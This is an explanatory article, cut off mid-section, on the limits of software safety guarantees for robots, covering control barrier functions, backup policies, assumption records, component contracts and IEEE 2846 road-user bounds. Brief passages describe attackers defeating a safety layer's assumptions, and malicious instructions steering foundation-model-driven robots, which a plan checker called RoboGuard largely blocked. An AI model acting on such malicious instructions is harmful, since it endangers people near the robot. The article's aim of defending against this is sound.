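# Limits of software safety guarantees for robots under physical interference, extreme forces and poor sensing

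## How a robot safety layer works and what its guarantee assumes

A robot safety layer is software that runs between the program steering a robot and the robot's motors. It checks each command and blocks or changes any that would lead to a collision, a fall or another failure the designers specified in advance. Engineers have applied the idea to road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, robot arms and walking machines. Many safety layers come with a guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the robot never enters a failure state. Every such proof relies on assumptions about the robot's body, sensors and surroundings, and it no longer applies if a hard shove, a fogged camera or a saboteur makes one of them false.

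One safety layer in service, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, is designed to leave the pilot's commands alone until it detects a coming crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

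### Between the task controller and the motors

The task controller produces the command for doing the job, and can be a human operator, a conventional program or a neural network. The safety layer receives that command and the state estimate, which is the robot's calculation of its own position and motion and its surroundings. It then sends out its own command. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the layer's first priority is to keep the robot within the stated limits. Its second is to stay as close to the command it received as those limits allow.

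Below the layer, motor drives turn the command into torque and brakes turn it into friction. Neither has any information about obstacles. Emergency stops also act at this level. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the three kinds of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1: cutting the power at once, braking under control and then cutting the power, and braking under control with the power left on. All three end the motion, whereas a safety layer can let the robot continue at half the speed or on a path half a metre to the left.

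The safety layer's proof covers any command the task controller sends, so engineers do not have to repeat the proof when they retrain or replace that controller. The proof also does not get harder as the controller becomes more complex.

On legged robots, a learned walking controller often stands between the commands and the joints. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety layer above such a controller on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The layer changes the walking velocity that the controller receives and leaves the joint torques to the controller, so the safety guarantee has to account for the gap between commanded and actual motion. *SHIELD* treats that gap as random and learns its distribution from recorded walks. The result is a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps, which is weaker than a guarantee that holds in every case.

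### The safe set

A robot may be unable to avoid a collision even though it has not hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but no driver could prevent the crash. The safe set contains only the states from which the robot can still avoid failure, given the assumptions, so its size depends on the brakes as well as on the obstacles.

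A 60 kg wheeled robot drives straight at a wall at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s². Stopping from speed v at a constant braking rate a takes v²/(2a) metres, so this robot needs 1.5²/(2·3) = 0.375 m. The stop lasts half a second and requires a braking force of 60·3 = 180 newtons. The robot is in the safe set whenever the clear distance ahead, d, is at least v²/(2a). At 0.75 m/s it would need only about 9 cm.

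The difference between the two distances is the robot's spare room:

h = d − v²/(2a)

This number, h, is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative once it is too late to stop. For a robot moving at 1.5 m/s with 1 m of clear floor ahead, h is 0.625 m.

### The barrier condition and the nearest safe command

A control barrier function is a function of the state, like h, that is positive inside the safe set and has one further property. In every state of the set, some command within the motors' limits satisfies

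rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The robot may use up its spare room, but no faster than a fixed fraction α of what remains per second. Far from the edge that permits a brisk approach. On the edge itself, h must not fall at all. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, state a more general condition, in which any increasing function of h that vanishes at zero can replace α·h. They trace the proof to Nagumo's theorem: a robot can remain in a set if, at every point of the boundary, some command makes it move along the boundary or inward.

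For the wheeled robot the condition turns into a speed rule. The clear distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u, so h changes at the rate −v − v·u/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a·(α·h/v − 1)

With α set to 2 per second and the robot moving at 1.5 m/s, the limits come out as follows.

| Clear distance d | Spare room h | Highest acceleration allowed |
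|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.125 m | +1.5 m/s² |
| 1.125 m | 0.75 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 1.0 m | 0.625 m | −0.5 m/s² |
| 0.6 m | 0.225 m | −2.1 m/s² |
| 0.375 m | 0 | −3.0 m/s² (full braking) |

Full braking holds h constant, which satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, so h is a valid control barrier function for this robot. A larger α would delay the intervention and make it harsher.

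A safety filter, in the strict sense, is a safety layer that changes a command as little as possible while keeping the robot in its safe set. At each control cycle, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the command with the least squared distance from the task controller's command, among those that the motors can deliver and the barrier condition permits. For the wheeled robot, this is the lower of the requested acceleration and the limit in the table. For a robot with many motors, the barrier condition is still linear in the command if the commands enter the equations of motion linearly. The optimisation is then a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve in real time.

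Finding a valid h is much harder than using one. The distance d alone is not valid, because it changes at the rate −v whatever the motors do at that instant. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, show a subtler failure on a pendulum that a motor balances upright. The permitted angles and angular speeds form an ellipse. Torque has no immediate effect on the function when the pendulum is momentarily at rest at the greatest permitted angle, and the strict form of the condition fails there. Tilting the ellipse fixes the problem. Cosner (2025), in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, warns that assuming a given function is a control barrier function is a stronger assumption than assuming that some controller could keep the robot in the set.

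### Reachability analysis and backup policies

Reachability analysis computes the safe set, so a designer doesn't have to guess it. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest clearance the robot would ever have if it used the best possible commands from then on. The safe set contains every state where this value is zero or more, and no larger safe set exists. For the wheeled robot, the best command is full braking and the value is d − v²/(2a), the same h as before. The simplest safety layer built this way passes every command until the value drops to zero, then switches to the best command. Wang and colleagues note that this switching can make a robot jerk back and forth at the boundary of the safe set. The amount of computation is a larger obstacle. The usual method solves for the value on a grid of states, and Gao and colleagues point out that the work grows exponentially with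 the number of state variables.

A backup-policy layer tests one escape at a time instead of computing the whole set of safe states. The designer supplies the escape, a fallback action for when the normal command is unsafe or an assumption has failed. The software simulates the escape from the current state and accepts that state if the robot stays clear of obstacles and ends somewhere it can remain, such as at a standstill. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs. Backup CBF turns the simulated escape into barrier conditions and picks the permitted command nearest to the task controller's. Model predictive shielding approves the task controller's command for one control interval if the escape would still work afterwards. With 50-millisecond intervals, the wheeled robot would travel 0.075 m at constant speed during the interval and then need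 0.375 m to brake. Gatekeeper searches for the longest time the robot can follow the task controller before it has to escape. All three base their safety check on the escape, so they tend to be over-cautious and may intervene even where the task controller would have avoided the obstacle by itself. If obstacles move, the simulation must compare each point of the escape with where they will be at that time, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) explains.

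The right fallback action depends on the robot's body. Braking suits a wheeled robot, but a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall, so it may have to step or kneel first. A fixed-wing aircraft needs a safe circular path to fly.

### The guarantee as a conditional

For a filter that uses a control barrier function, the guarantee reads:

A robot that starts in the safe set stays in it if the model of its motion is right, the disturbance stays within its bound, the state estimate is close enough to the truth, the computation finishes on time and the motors carry out the command.

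A disturbance is anything that affects the robot's motion but is left out of its model, such as a push, wind or slippery ground. The disturbance bound is the size of the largest disturbance that the designers claim the guarantee covers.

At every instant, the filter selects a command for which the computed rate of change of h is at least −α·h. If the real rate of change equals the computed one, the product h·e^(αt) never decreases, because its rate of change is e^(αt) times the sum of h's rate of change and α·h, and that sum is never negative. So h at time t is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which means that h never reaches zero if it starts positive. On a physical robot, this guarantee can fail if the computed rate of change does not stay at or above −α·h at every instant, or if it differs from the real one.

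The filter uses the model when it computes the rate of change from the equations of motion. Suppose someone loads 30 kg onto the wheeled robot and nobody updates the software. The same 180 N braking force now slows the loaded robot, which weighs 90 kg, at only 2 m/s², and the stopping distance grows to 0.56 m. If the robot starts braking 0.375 m from the wall, where the software still places the edge of the safe set, it hits the wall at about 0.87 m/s.

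A disturbance adds a term to the real rate of change. Cosner considers a disturbance that never exceeds a size D and a function h that changes by at most b per unit of change in the state. The real rate can then fall short of the computed one by b·D, and h can drop as low as −b·D/α. This means the robot is only guaranteed to stay within a larger set than its designers intended, and part of that set may lie inside the wall. The plain filter's guarantee for the original set strictly holds only when there is no disturbance, so robust versions add a margin. The result also requires the motors to have enough spare force to pull the robot back, but the wheeled robot at the edge of its safe set is already braking as hard as it can.

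The state estimate matters because the filter evaluates h at the robot's estimated position. If a range sensor overstates the distance to a wall by 10 cm, the filter allows the robot to drive to a point 10 cm behind the wall's surface.

A robot's computer issues commands at intervals, holding each one while it computes the next. Gao and colleagues stress that a proof in continuous time does not automatically extend to sampled or delayed control. They count sensing, processing, queueing, communication and the motors' response as parts of the delay. During a total delay of 100 milliseconds, the wheeled robot travels 0.15 m, or 40% of its stopping distance.

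The last premise, that the motors carry out their commands, has been tested on a full-size truck. Alan and colleagues designed a filter to keep the truck at a safe distance behind another vehicle, and it worked in simulation. On the road, the truck's braking system behaved in ways that the model left out, and the truck got too close. After they measured the discrepancy and strengthened the filter, the truck kept a safe distance in the experiments as well.

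The mathematical guarantee also requires that h be a valid control barrier function, so that a permitted command always exists, and that the robot start inside the safe set. Engineers can verify h by analysis before deployment. But the robot can also end up outside the safe set during operation, as happens immediately if a person steps out 0.3 m ahead of it while it is moving at full speed.

If one of these assumptions is false, the proof no longer rules out a crash, though the robot may still have enough margin to avoid one. Cosner warns of false confidence, because the assumptions rarely hold exactly in practice.

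### Strong forces, poor sensing and deliberate acts

Strong forces can exceed the disturbance bound. They can also violate the assumption that the motors can carry out the filter's command, since a robot using all its torque to resist a shove has none left to do so.

Poor sensing makes the state estimate less accurate, and a slow perception system also makes it late. Gao and colleagues point out that one stale estimate can cause errors in both the planner and the safety filter, so that two apparent safeguards fail together.

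An attacker can target any of the guarantee's assumptions by pushing the robot, covering a camera or feeding in false readings. The attacker can also wait until the robot is at the edge of its safe set, where the smallest push is enough to move it out, so statistics about accidental pushes can't be used to estimate how often this will happen.

### Robots run by large models

Foundation models are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In robots, they interpret instructions and plan, and vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written request directly into movement commands. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that such robots need a safety layer separate from the model. Training a model to behave well improves its typical behaviour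 but does not stop a bad output from reaching the motors. Real-world training data also contain few catastrophic failures, so the model gets the least training on the worst cases. Engineers can also audit or update a separate layer without retraining the model. The wheeled robot's filter illustrates the benefit of separation, because its limit on u depends on distance and speed and is the same whether the requested acceleration comes from a person, a program or a neural network.

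A barrier function covers only physical safety, which Kim and colleagues distinguish from whether an action makes sense in its context and whether people find the robot's behaviour predictable and trustworthy. It can keep an arm from striking someone, but it cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a given situation. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that obeys every force and speed limit while it carries a cup to a destination that an attacker chose. Because h does not represent the purpose of a movement, the layer does not block a harmful task made up of safe movements.

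Kim and colleagues therefore add a second gate, which screens plans before the robot acts on them. In their example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule about hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. With both gates, the robot keeps 1.0 m from the child instead of the usual 0.3 m, slows down and puts the pan somewhere else. The example is hypothetical, and the paper argues for the design without testing it. Plan screening in general has some experimental support. Gao and colleagues report that a plan checker called RoboGuard cut the success rate of attacks through malicious instructions from 92.3% to 2.3% when the attackers did not adapt to it. RoboGuard's protection depends on complete rules and an accurate description of the scene.

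There is a stronger case for adding a separate safety layer than for relying on it alone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a plan checker built on a foundation model may share training data with the model it checks, and so make the same mistakes. They also acknowledge that the physical filter needs a predefined list of unsafe states and an accurate model of the robot's motion, both of which often fail in the unstructured places where these robots are meant to work.

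## Writing down the assumptions so that they can be checked

Nobody can test the conditions of a safety layer's guarantee unless those conditions are stated in numbers. If the maker claims only that the robot is "robust to external disturbances", no experiment could contradict the claim, because the maker can always reply that a shove that knocked the robot over was too hard.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, count a statement as an assumption only if it could be either true or false. They left out sentences such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing would count as a violation. In 104 research papers on control, verification and runtime safety, they found 423 assumptions supporting 321 guarantees. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception.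 The survey covers published research, so engineers may check more in practice than these papers mention.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that a proof cannot show that its model matches the world. Someone has to establish that separately, one assumption at a time.

### The assumption record

For each assumption, the designer fills in eight entries. For a push on the 60 kg wheeled robot, they might be:

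- quantity and unit: horizontal force on the body, in newtons
- where it applies: any side, up to 0.6 m above the ground
- bound: 60
- kind of bound: peak
- duration: up to 1 second
- evidence: pushes with a force gauge, and a survey of how hard passers-by push
- monitoring: measured acceleration compared with commanded acceleration
- response: brake to a standstill

The bound changes the safe set. The robot brakes with 180 N, and a steady 60 N push towards the wall leaves 120 N, which slows it at 2 m/s² instead of 3 m/s². From 1.5 m/s it then needs 0.56 m to stop instead of 0.375 m. To tolerate this push, a filter has to start braking about 19 cm earlier.

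Height matters because a high push can tip the robot. A robot that is 0.5 m wide and weighs 589 N starts to tip sideways when force times height exceeds 589 × 0.25 = 147 newton-metres. That takes 368 N at a height of 0.4 m but only 147 N at 1 m. Duration matters because a force adds speed for as long as it lasts. If the wheels roll freely, 60 N adds 0.2 m/s in a fifth of a second and 1 m/s in a full second.

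The simplest bound limits the peak size of a disturbance. A limit on the rate of change suits a controller that can resist a strong force if it builds up slowly. A limit on the total over time, or effort budget, allows a short hard shove but not a long one. Some bounds count events. For example, Li and colleagues describe a safety proof that requires that no more than k of any m consecutive sensor readings are missing. A probability bound also needs a unit, such as per reading, per stop or per hour.

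*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitoring and response scheme in which software checks some conditions before each action and others after it. Any violation halts the robot, and the software then rejects all further actions, so the planner cannot override the halt. But "halt" may be too vague an entry in the written assumptions. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22 degrees and spilled it. When the controller took the liquid's motion into account, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt was about 5 degrees.

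Once the record is filled in, a test can refute either the guarantee or the assumption. If someone pushes with 50 N for half a second and the robot hits the wall, the guarantee is false. If passers-by push with 90 N, the assumption is false on that pavement, but the guarantee may still be correct for the pushes it covers.

The record also needs to list the operating conditions for which the designers claim the guarantee, namely the places, weather, people, loads and speeds. These have to be just as checkable. For example, "air temperature above 2 °C" is better than "good weather" because a robot can measure it before setting out. Li and colleagues add that a guarantee should specify whether it depends on the starting state and, if so, how large the set of permitted starting states is.

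### Contracts between components

Many of a safety layer's assumptions concern other software on the same robot. For example, a safety filter may need distances accurate to 10 cm, and the perception software may provide them only in daylight. An assume-guarantee contract records the conditions each component needs and the output it delivers under those conditions. One component's guarantee then serves as the next one's assumption. If an assumption is false, the contract requires nothing of that component, so all guarantees that depend on its output no longer apply.

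*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) works this out for a simulated warehouse robot. The robot drives 12 m to a dock at up to 0.5 m/s and must stay at least 0.40 m from a worker who crosses its path. Three components were fixed.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Robot turns at no more than 0.8 rad/s while a person is in view | Reports at most 0.40 s old that overstate the clearance by at most 0.30 m |
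| Localisation | No turn faster than 1.0 rad/s in the 2 s before a stop | Position within 0.05 m and heading within 0.03 rad at rest |
| Drive | Commanded turning at no more than 1.0 rad/s | Travel at most 0.02 m beyond what the commanded speeds imply |

All three assumptions restrict the fourth component, the local controller, which chooses speed and turning. Perception needs a limit on turning speed because the camera image and the laser scan stop lining up in fast turns. Someone who writes a controller from a description of the delivery task alone would have no reason to include that limit.

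The controller must also allow for the tolerances in the guarantees. The actual clearance can be smaller than the reported one. To ensure an actual clearance of 0.40 m, the controller must add 0.30 m for perception error, 0.04 m for small tolerances in the robot's and the worker's movement, the distance the robot has travelled since the observation, and 1.5 m for every second in which the worker could have been approaching. At full speed, with an observation 0.40 s old and 0.05 s until the next command, the reported clearance has to be at least 0.74 + 0.225 + 0.675 = 1.64 m.

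Damera and colleagues used an operation called the quotient to compute the least restrictive requirement on the controller that still makes the whole robot safe. They then tightened it to refer only to signals the controller can observe, and compared the result with a requirement that stated only the mission and treated the other components as perfect. Of 384 candidate controllers, 12 met the tightened requirement, and all 12 were safe. The mission-only requirement was met by 112, of which 88 were unsafe when the other components performed at the limits of their contracts.

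A language model picked one of those 88 unsafe controllers. Ordinary testing did not expose the problem, because the controller kept the worker safe in all 30 standard runs. The researchers then searched for a situation in which every component only just met its contract. In that situation, the controller broke the clearance rule in 6 of 22 runs and came within 0.14 m of the worker. This failure rate does not describe normal operation, because the researchers were looking for a bad case.

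Another controller broke the localisation assumption by spinning at 1.2 rad/s shortly before the dock. In all nine runs, the robot reported that it had docked when it was 0.26 m away. The controller had passed every test that used a perfect stand-in for the localisation software, because the stand-in gives the correct position however fast the robot spins.

Contracts also help trace a failure to its source. In this study, a fixed component that fails is normally responsible, but the controller is responsible if it had already broken that component's assumption. The tightened requirement can be over-cautious. When the researchers doubled the permitted age of perception reports to 0.80 s, 12 of 288 simpler controllers were still safe. The tightened requirement accepted none of these 12, although the quotient accepted them all.

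### What multiplying probabilities requires

A contract can give a probability instead of a strict guarantee. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers for systems that a language model directs. The first checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules, the second checks that the surroundings are within the operating conditions, and the third keeps the motion safe. The paper's example is a robot that visits residents in a care home, with illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 that the layers meet their guarantees.

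Multiplying them gives 0.787, so about one run in five would violate at least one guarantee. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one layer doesn't change the probability of failure in the others. Layers that share a language model or a camera are unlikely to fail independently.

Without independence, the three numbers give only a range. The failure probabilities are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. If the failures never coincide, they add up to 0.23 and the robot is safe in 77% of runs. If they overlap as much as possible, the least reliable layer sets the limit and the robot is safe in 90%. An exact answer needs conditional probabilities:

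P(all three hold) = P(first holds) × P(second holds, given the first) × P(third holds, given both)

Bensalem and colleagues assume conditional values of 0.94 and 0.96 and obtain 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. To measure such values, testers would have to score the second layer only on runs where the first worked, and the third only on runs where the first two worked.

Some of the paper's other figures are wrong or inconsistent. It presents 0.830 as a lower bound that accounts for pairs of layers failing together, but the formula gives an upper bound. The paper's exact calculation from the same inputs gives a lower value, 0.826. That calculation assumes any two layers fail together in 2% of runs, but the conditional values behind 0.857 imply 4.3% for the first two layers. The floor of 0.77 is correct and depends only on the three original numbers.

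Dependence matters much more when layers act as backups for one another. Suppose three safeguards with the same failure probabilities all protect against the same collision, which happens only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of a collision is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0004. If the failures coincide, it can be as high as 0.05, which is 125 times greater. A claim based on redundancy therefore needs evidence of independence, such as separate sensors and software.

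Li and colleagues recommend stating two probabilities:

P over data sets [ P over runs [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here α is the accepted risk per run, and δ is the accepted chance that the test data were misleadingly favourable. The 30 clean warehouse runs fit this form. If they were independent and typical of normal operation, the calculation in Damera and colleagues shows with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 9.5% per run, which is a weak result for a robot that works near people.

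### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour on the road

Makers of automated vehicles have to make assumptions about how other road users will behave, because a car that allowed for every physically possible movement of every pedestrian could hardly drive through a town. In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard that lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of automated driving systems have to consider in their safety models. These assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which *Overview of IEEE 2846* (IEEE, 2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

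The standard lists assumptions by scenario. For a car following another vehicle, they cover how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, they include walking speed, reaction time and how quickly the person can change direction. Other scenarios deal with oncoming traffic and junctions where something blocks the view. The overview writes the bounds as symbols, such as "braking ≤ β_max", so developers know which assumptions to make but have to find the numbers themselves.

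Two later documents extend IEEE 2846. Amendment 2846a-2025 adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road users, according to IEEE. Its approved draft was on sale in May 2026, and the formal version was due that summer (IEEE, 2026). The recommended practice IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025 (IEEE, 2025), gives advice on choosing values for a given situation and updating them as the situation develops. It also covers validation, in which developers check how the safety model behaves with those values. IEEE's working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the scope of 2846 and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. In contract terms, the standard helps to fill in the assumptions about the surroundings but leaves the perception contract to the manufacturer.

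*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) tried to find values for the symbols. It used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The program treated each car in turn as the automated one, found the moments that matched four scenarios, and took the most extreme value of each quantity as its bound.

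| Behaviour | Cases | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's speed while crossing | 1,464 | 8.24 m/s |
| Cyclist's speed while crossing | 173 | 13.13 m/s |
| Braking of a vehicle ahead | 328 | 2.01 m/s² |
| Braking of a pedestrian ahead on the road | 3 | 0.95 m/s² |
| Sideways speed of a cyclist alongside | 73 | 0.0 m/s |

The method is easy to repeat, but several of these values would be dangerous as bounds. The last one implies that a cyclist never swerves towards a car. The braking figure shows only that nobody braked hard during those three hours. According to the IEEE overview, German rules let a vehicle assume that the one in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². From 50 km/h, a car stops in about 10 m at that rate and in 48 m at 2.01 m/s², so a following car that relied on the campus figure could leave far too small a gap. Certad and colleagues warn that two of the scenarios had too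 few pedestrian cases, and the largest value in a small sample is a poor guide to how often people exceed it.

### Who decides what is foreseeable

The definition requires a "credible or measurable" rate but gives no minimum, so someone has to choose one. The IEEE overview describes the working group's members as car makers, mobility companies, suppliers, universities and governments. It does not mention organisations of pedestrians, cyclists or disabled people, who bear much of the risk if a bound is too low. Regulators set a few values, such as the German braking figure, and developers choose most of the rest. A court may later disagree about what they should have foreseen.

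Choosing the most extreme value for pedestrian speed would leave a robot hardly able to move on a busy pavement. The IEEE overview lists published speeds ranging from 1.5 m/s, an average at crossings, to 12.4 m/s for a person running. The wheeled robot needs 0.6 seconds to stop, including a 0.1-second delay. In that time, someone walking towards it at 1.8 m/s covers 1.1 m, and someone running at 12.4 m/s covers 7.4 m. A robot that allowed for the runner would therefore have to stop whenever anyone within about 8 m might start sprinting towards it.

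The rate also depends on the size of the fleet. An event that happens once in 100,000 km will probably not occur in a 2,000 km trial, but a fleet of a thousand robots that each cover 15 km a day will encounter it about once a week.

When designers declare such an event out of scope, the proof no longer covers it. They may then leave it out of the tests and give the robot no way to detect or respond to it. The exclusion can also shift the blame. The warehouse contracts assume that nobody comes within 0.40 m of the robot outside the camera's view. If a worker does so and the robot gets too close, the scoring rule attributes the failure to the environment. That is a fair way to judge the controller, but it does not protect the worker, and the real fault may be that the robot has too few cameras.

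Tsai and colleagues explicitly exclude hostile physical conditions from their proposal for household robots. They state two premises, that no faulty component can bypass the safety mechanism and that the robot still has enough information, time and control to act. When it is too late to prevent harm, they aim to limit it. They also want a safety claim to specify who may change or bypass the protection and which means of recovery remain. An excluded event can therefore stay in the record without a guarantee, listed with a monitor, a response and the name of the person who accepted the exclusion.

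### A worked record for a delivery robot

The table below is for the same 60 kg robot, now delivering parcels on pavements at up to 1.5 m/s. The claim is that the robot stops before it touches a person or an obstacle. The operating conditions are paved footpaths without snow or ice, in daylight or under street lighting. All numbers are illustrative, and the evidence column lists what a maker would need to produce.

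The assumptions have to work in combination. Suppose a 60 N push from behind begins just as an obstacle appears. During the 0.1 s delay, the robot travels 0.155 m and speeds up to 1.6 m/s. It then needs another 0.64 m to brake to a stop at 2 m/s². With 0.10 m added for range error, the filter has to keep about 0.9 m free, compared with 0.525 m for the same delay without the push or range error. The stop takes 0.9 s, including the delay. A jogger approaching at 4 m/s covers 3.6 m in that time, so the robot has to react when the jogger is 4.5 m away. The range-error assumption holds only with some probability, so the overall claim does too.

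| Quantity and where it applies | Bound and kind | Duration | Evidence | Monitoring | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being pushed: horizontal force on the body, up to 0.6 m above ground | 60 N peak; 60 N·s in total over any 10 s | Up to 1 s per push | Force-gauge pushes from all sides; survey of passers-by | Measured against commanded acceleration; tilt sensor | Brake, stay still, alert operator |
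| Being lifted: load on each wheel | At least 50 N, minimum at every moment | Whole trip | Lifting tests at each corner; drives over kerbs | Load sensor at each wheel | Stop the wheels; restart only on the ground with a fresh position estimate |
| Sensor covered: widest blocked gap in the forward view | 2 degrees, peak | Every scan | Tests with tape, cloth, mud and hands | Missing laser returns; sudden darkness in the camera | Brake to a standstill; operator inspects before restart |
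| Range error: overstated distance to obstacles within 5 m | Over 0.10 m in at most 1 of 10,000 stops, probability | Each stop | Measured targets by day, by night and in rain | Disagreement between laser and camera | Slow to 0.5 m/s; stop if it continues |
| Grip: braking available on the route | At least 3 m/s², minimum | Whole stop | Brake tests on wet leaves, metal covers and slopes | Wheel slip; air temperature | Lower the speed limit or end the trip |
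| People: speed towards the robot | 4.0 m/s, peak | While within 5 m | Published jogging speeds; counts on the route | Tracked speed of each person | Brake at once and stay still |
| Delay: from sensor reading to braking force | 0.1 s, peak | Every control cycle | Timing logs at full computing load | Time stamps and an independent timer | Timer applies the brakes |
| Total mass, including the parcel | 60 kg, peak | Whole trip | Weighing; brake tests at full load | Wheel load sensors before departure and after each stop | Refuse to depart |

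## Setting numerical bounds from measurements

The delivery robot's record assumes pushes of at most 60 N, and range errors that exceed 0.10 m in at most 1 of 10,000 stops. Papers on safety filters often leave such numbers to the user. For example, *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) builds a filter from lower and upper bounds on the disturbance and suggests estimating them from data. The estimation method determines whether the guarantee covers every future run, a stated share of them, or only the runs in the log.

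### From a log to a list of errors

Few robots have a sensor that measures disturbances directly. Engineers usually compare each measured state with the one the model predicted. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses the one-step residual:

r = x(next) − f(x, u)

Here x is the measured state, u is the command and f is the model's prediction without any disturbance. Suppose the 60 kg robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² for 0.1 s. The model predicts 1.20 m/s, but the wheel sensors measure 1.24 m/s. The residual is 0.04 m/s, which corresponds to an average forward force of 24 N.

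That force could come from a push, a slope, worn brakes or noise in the speed reading. Averaging also hides short knocks, since 240 N for a hundredth of a second gives the same residual. In *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation*, Liu, Zhang and Lin (2026) faced a similar problem on a robot arm. Their software already produced a smooth estimate of the disturbance, but they used the noisier raw residual because smoothing removes fast changes and would have made the bound too low.

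### The largest error in the log

The simplest bound is the largest residual multiplied by a safety factor:

bound = m × max(|r₁|, …, |rₙ|), with m greater than 1

Gruber and Althoff object in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set* that there is no clear way to choose the factor m. A value large enough for unlimited operation may leave the robot hardly able to move.

Even without a factor, the largest error supports a precise claim if the samples are independent and come from the same conditions as future use. The 95% quantile is the value that 95% of errors stay below. One sample falls below it with probability 0.95, so all of 59 samples do so with probability 0.95^59, or about 0.049. An engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the largest of 59 errors is above the 95% quantile, and that at most 5% of future errors will be larger. For a quantile p and confidence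 C, the number of samples needed is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(p)

A 99% quantile needs 299 samples and a 99.9% quantile needs 2,995.

The same arithmetic applies to pass-or-fail tests. If the true failure rate is ε, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% confidence upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. For the 30 warehouse runs without a failure, the limit is 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. The delivery robot's range-error entry would need about 30,000 stops without an error above 0.10 m. If one such error occurs, the limit becomes about 4.7/n and the team needs about 47,000 stops.

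Robot logs often violate the independence condition. At ten readings a second, a robot collects 59 samples in six seconds, all of the same wall in the same light. Counting each drive or day as one sample, and using its largest error, is safer.

### The KTH localisation bound

In the doctoral thesis *Communication and Control Co-Design with Data-Driven Safety Guarantees for Networked Robots*, from KTH Royal Institute of Technology and Ericsson Research, Miksits (2025) made a real robot's safety filter account for a measured error. The robot, a Mobile YuMi Research Platform, had to avoid obstacles that only external sensors could detect. It relied on a map of the obstacles and its own estimated position.

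Miksits measured the gap between estimated and true position in experiments and designed a robust control barrier function for the worst-case error. The robot then navigated safely among obstacles in hardware experiments.

On the delivery robot, the filter would subtract the largest position error, e, from the spare room:

h = d − e − v²/(2a)

With e = 0.10 m, the robot at 1.5 m/s must start braking 0.475 m from the obstacle instead of 0.375 m. It also needs 0.2 m more width to pass between two obstacles.

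"Worst-case" here means the worst error that the measurements support. If that error came from 59 independent drives, up to 5% of later drives could still contain a larger error. The bound also applies only to the building, sensors and speeds used in the experiments.

A robot in service cannot measure its position error because it does not know its true position. It can only calculate its uncertainty, a region around the estimated position that probably contains the true one. The second part of the thesis uses this uncertainty. A robot sent sensor data over a network to a nearby server, which calculated the robot's position. Sending less data saved network capacity but could make the position less certain. The robot's motion also affected accuracy. Miksits calculated the permitted uncertainty from the distance to mapped obstacles, so the robot could tolerate more uncertainty in open space.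 Experiments on a real robot showed that it could trade speed against communication without compromising safety.

A fixed bound has to cover the largest estimation error. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes robots that track their motion with a camera and inertial sensors, and whose position error grows until the next global position fix. If most of the logged errors come from just after a fix, a bound based on them will be too small just before the next one.

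### The smallest set that explains every run

Set-membership identification fits the model and the disturbance bound together. Gruber and Althoff use a linear model:

x(next) = A·x + B·u + w, with w in the set W

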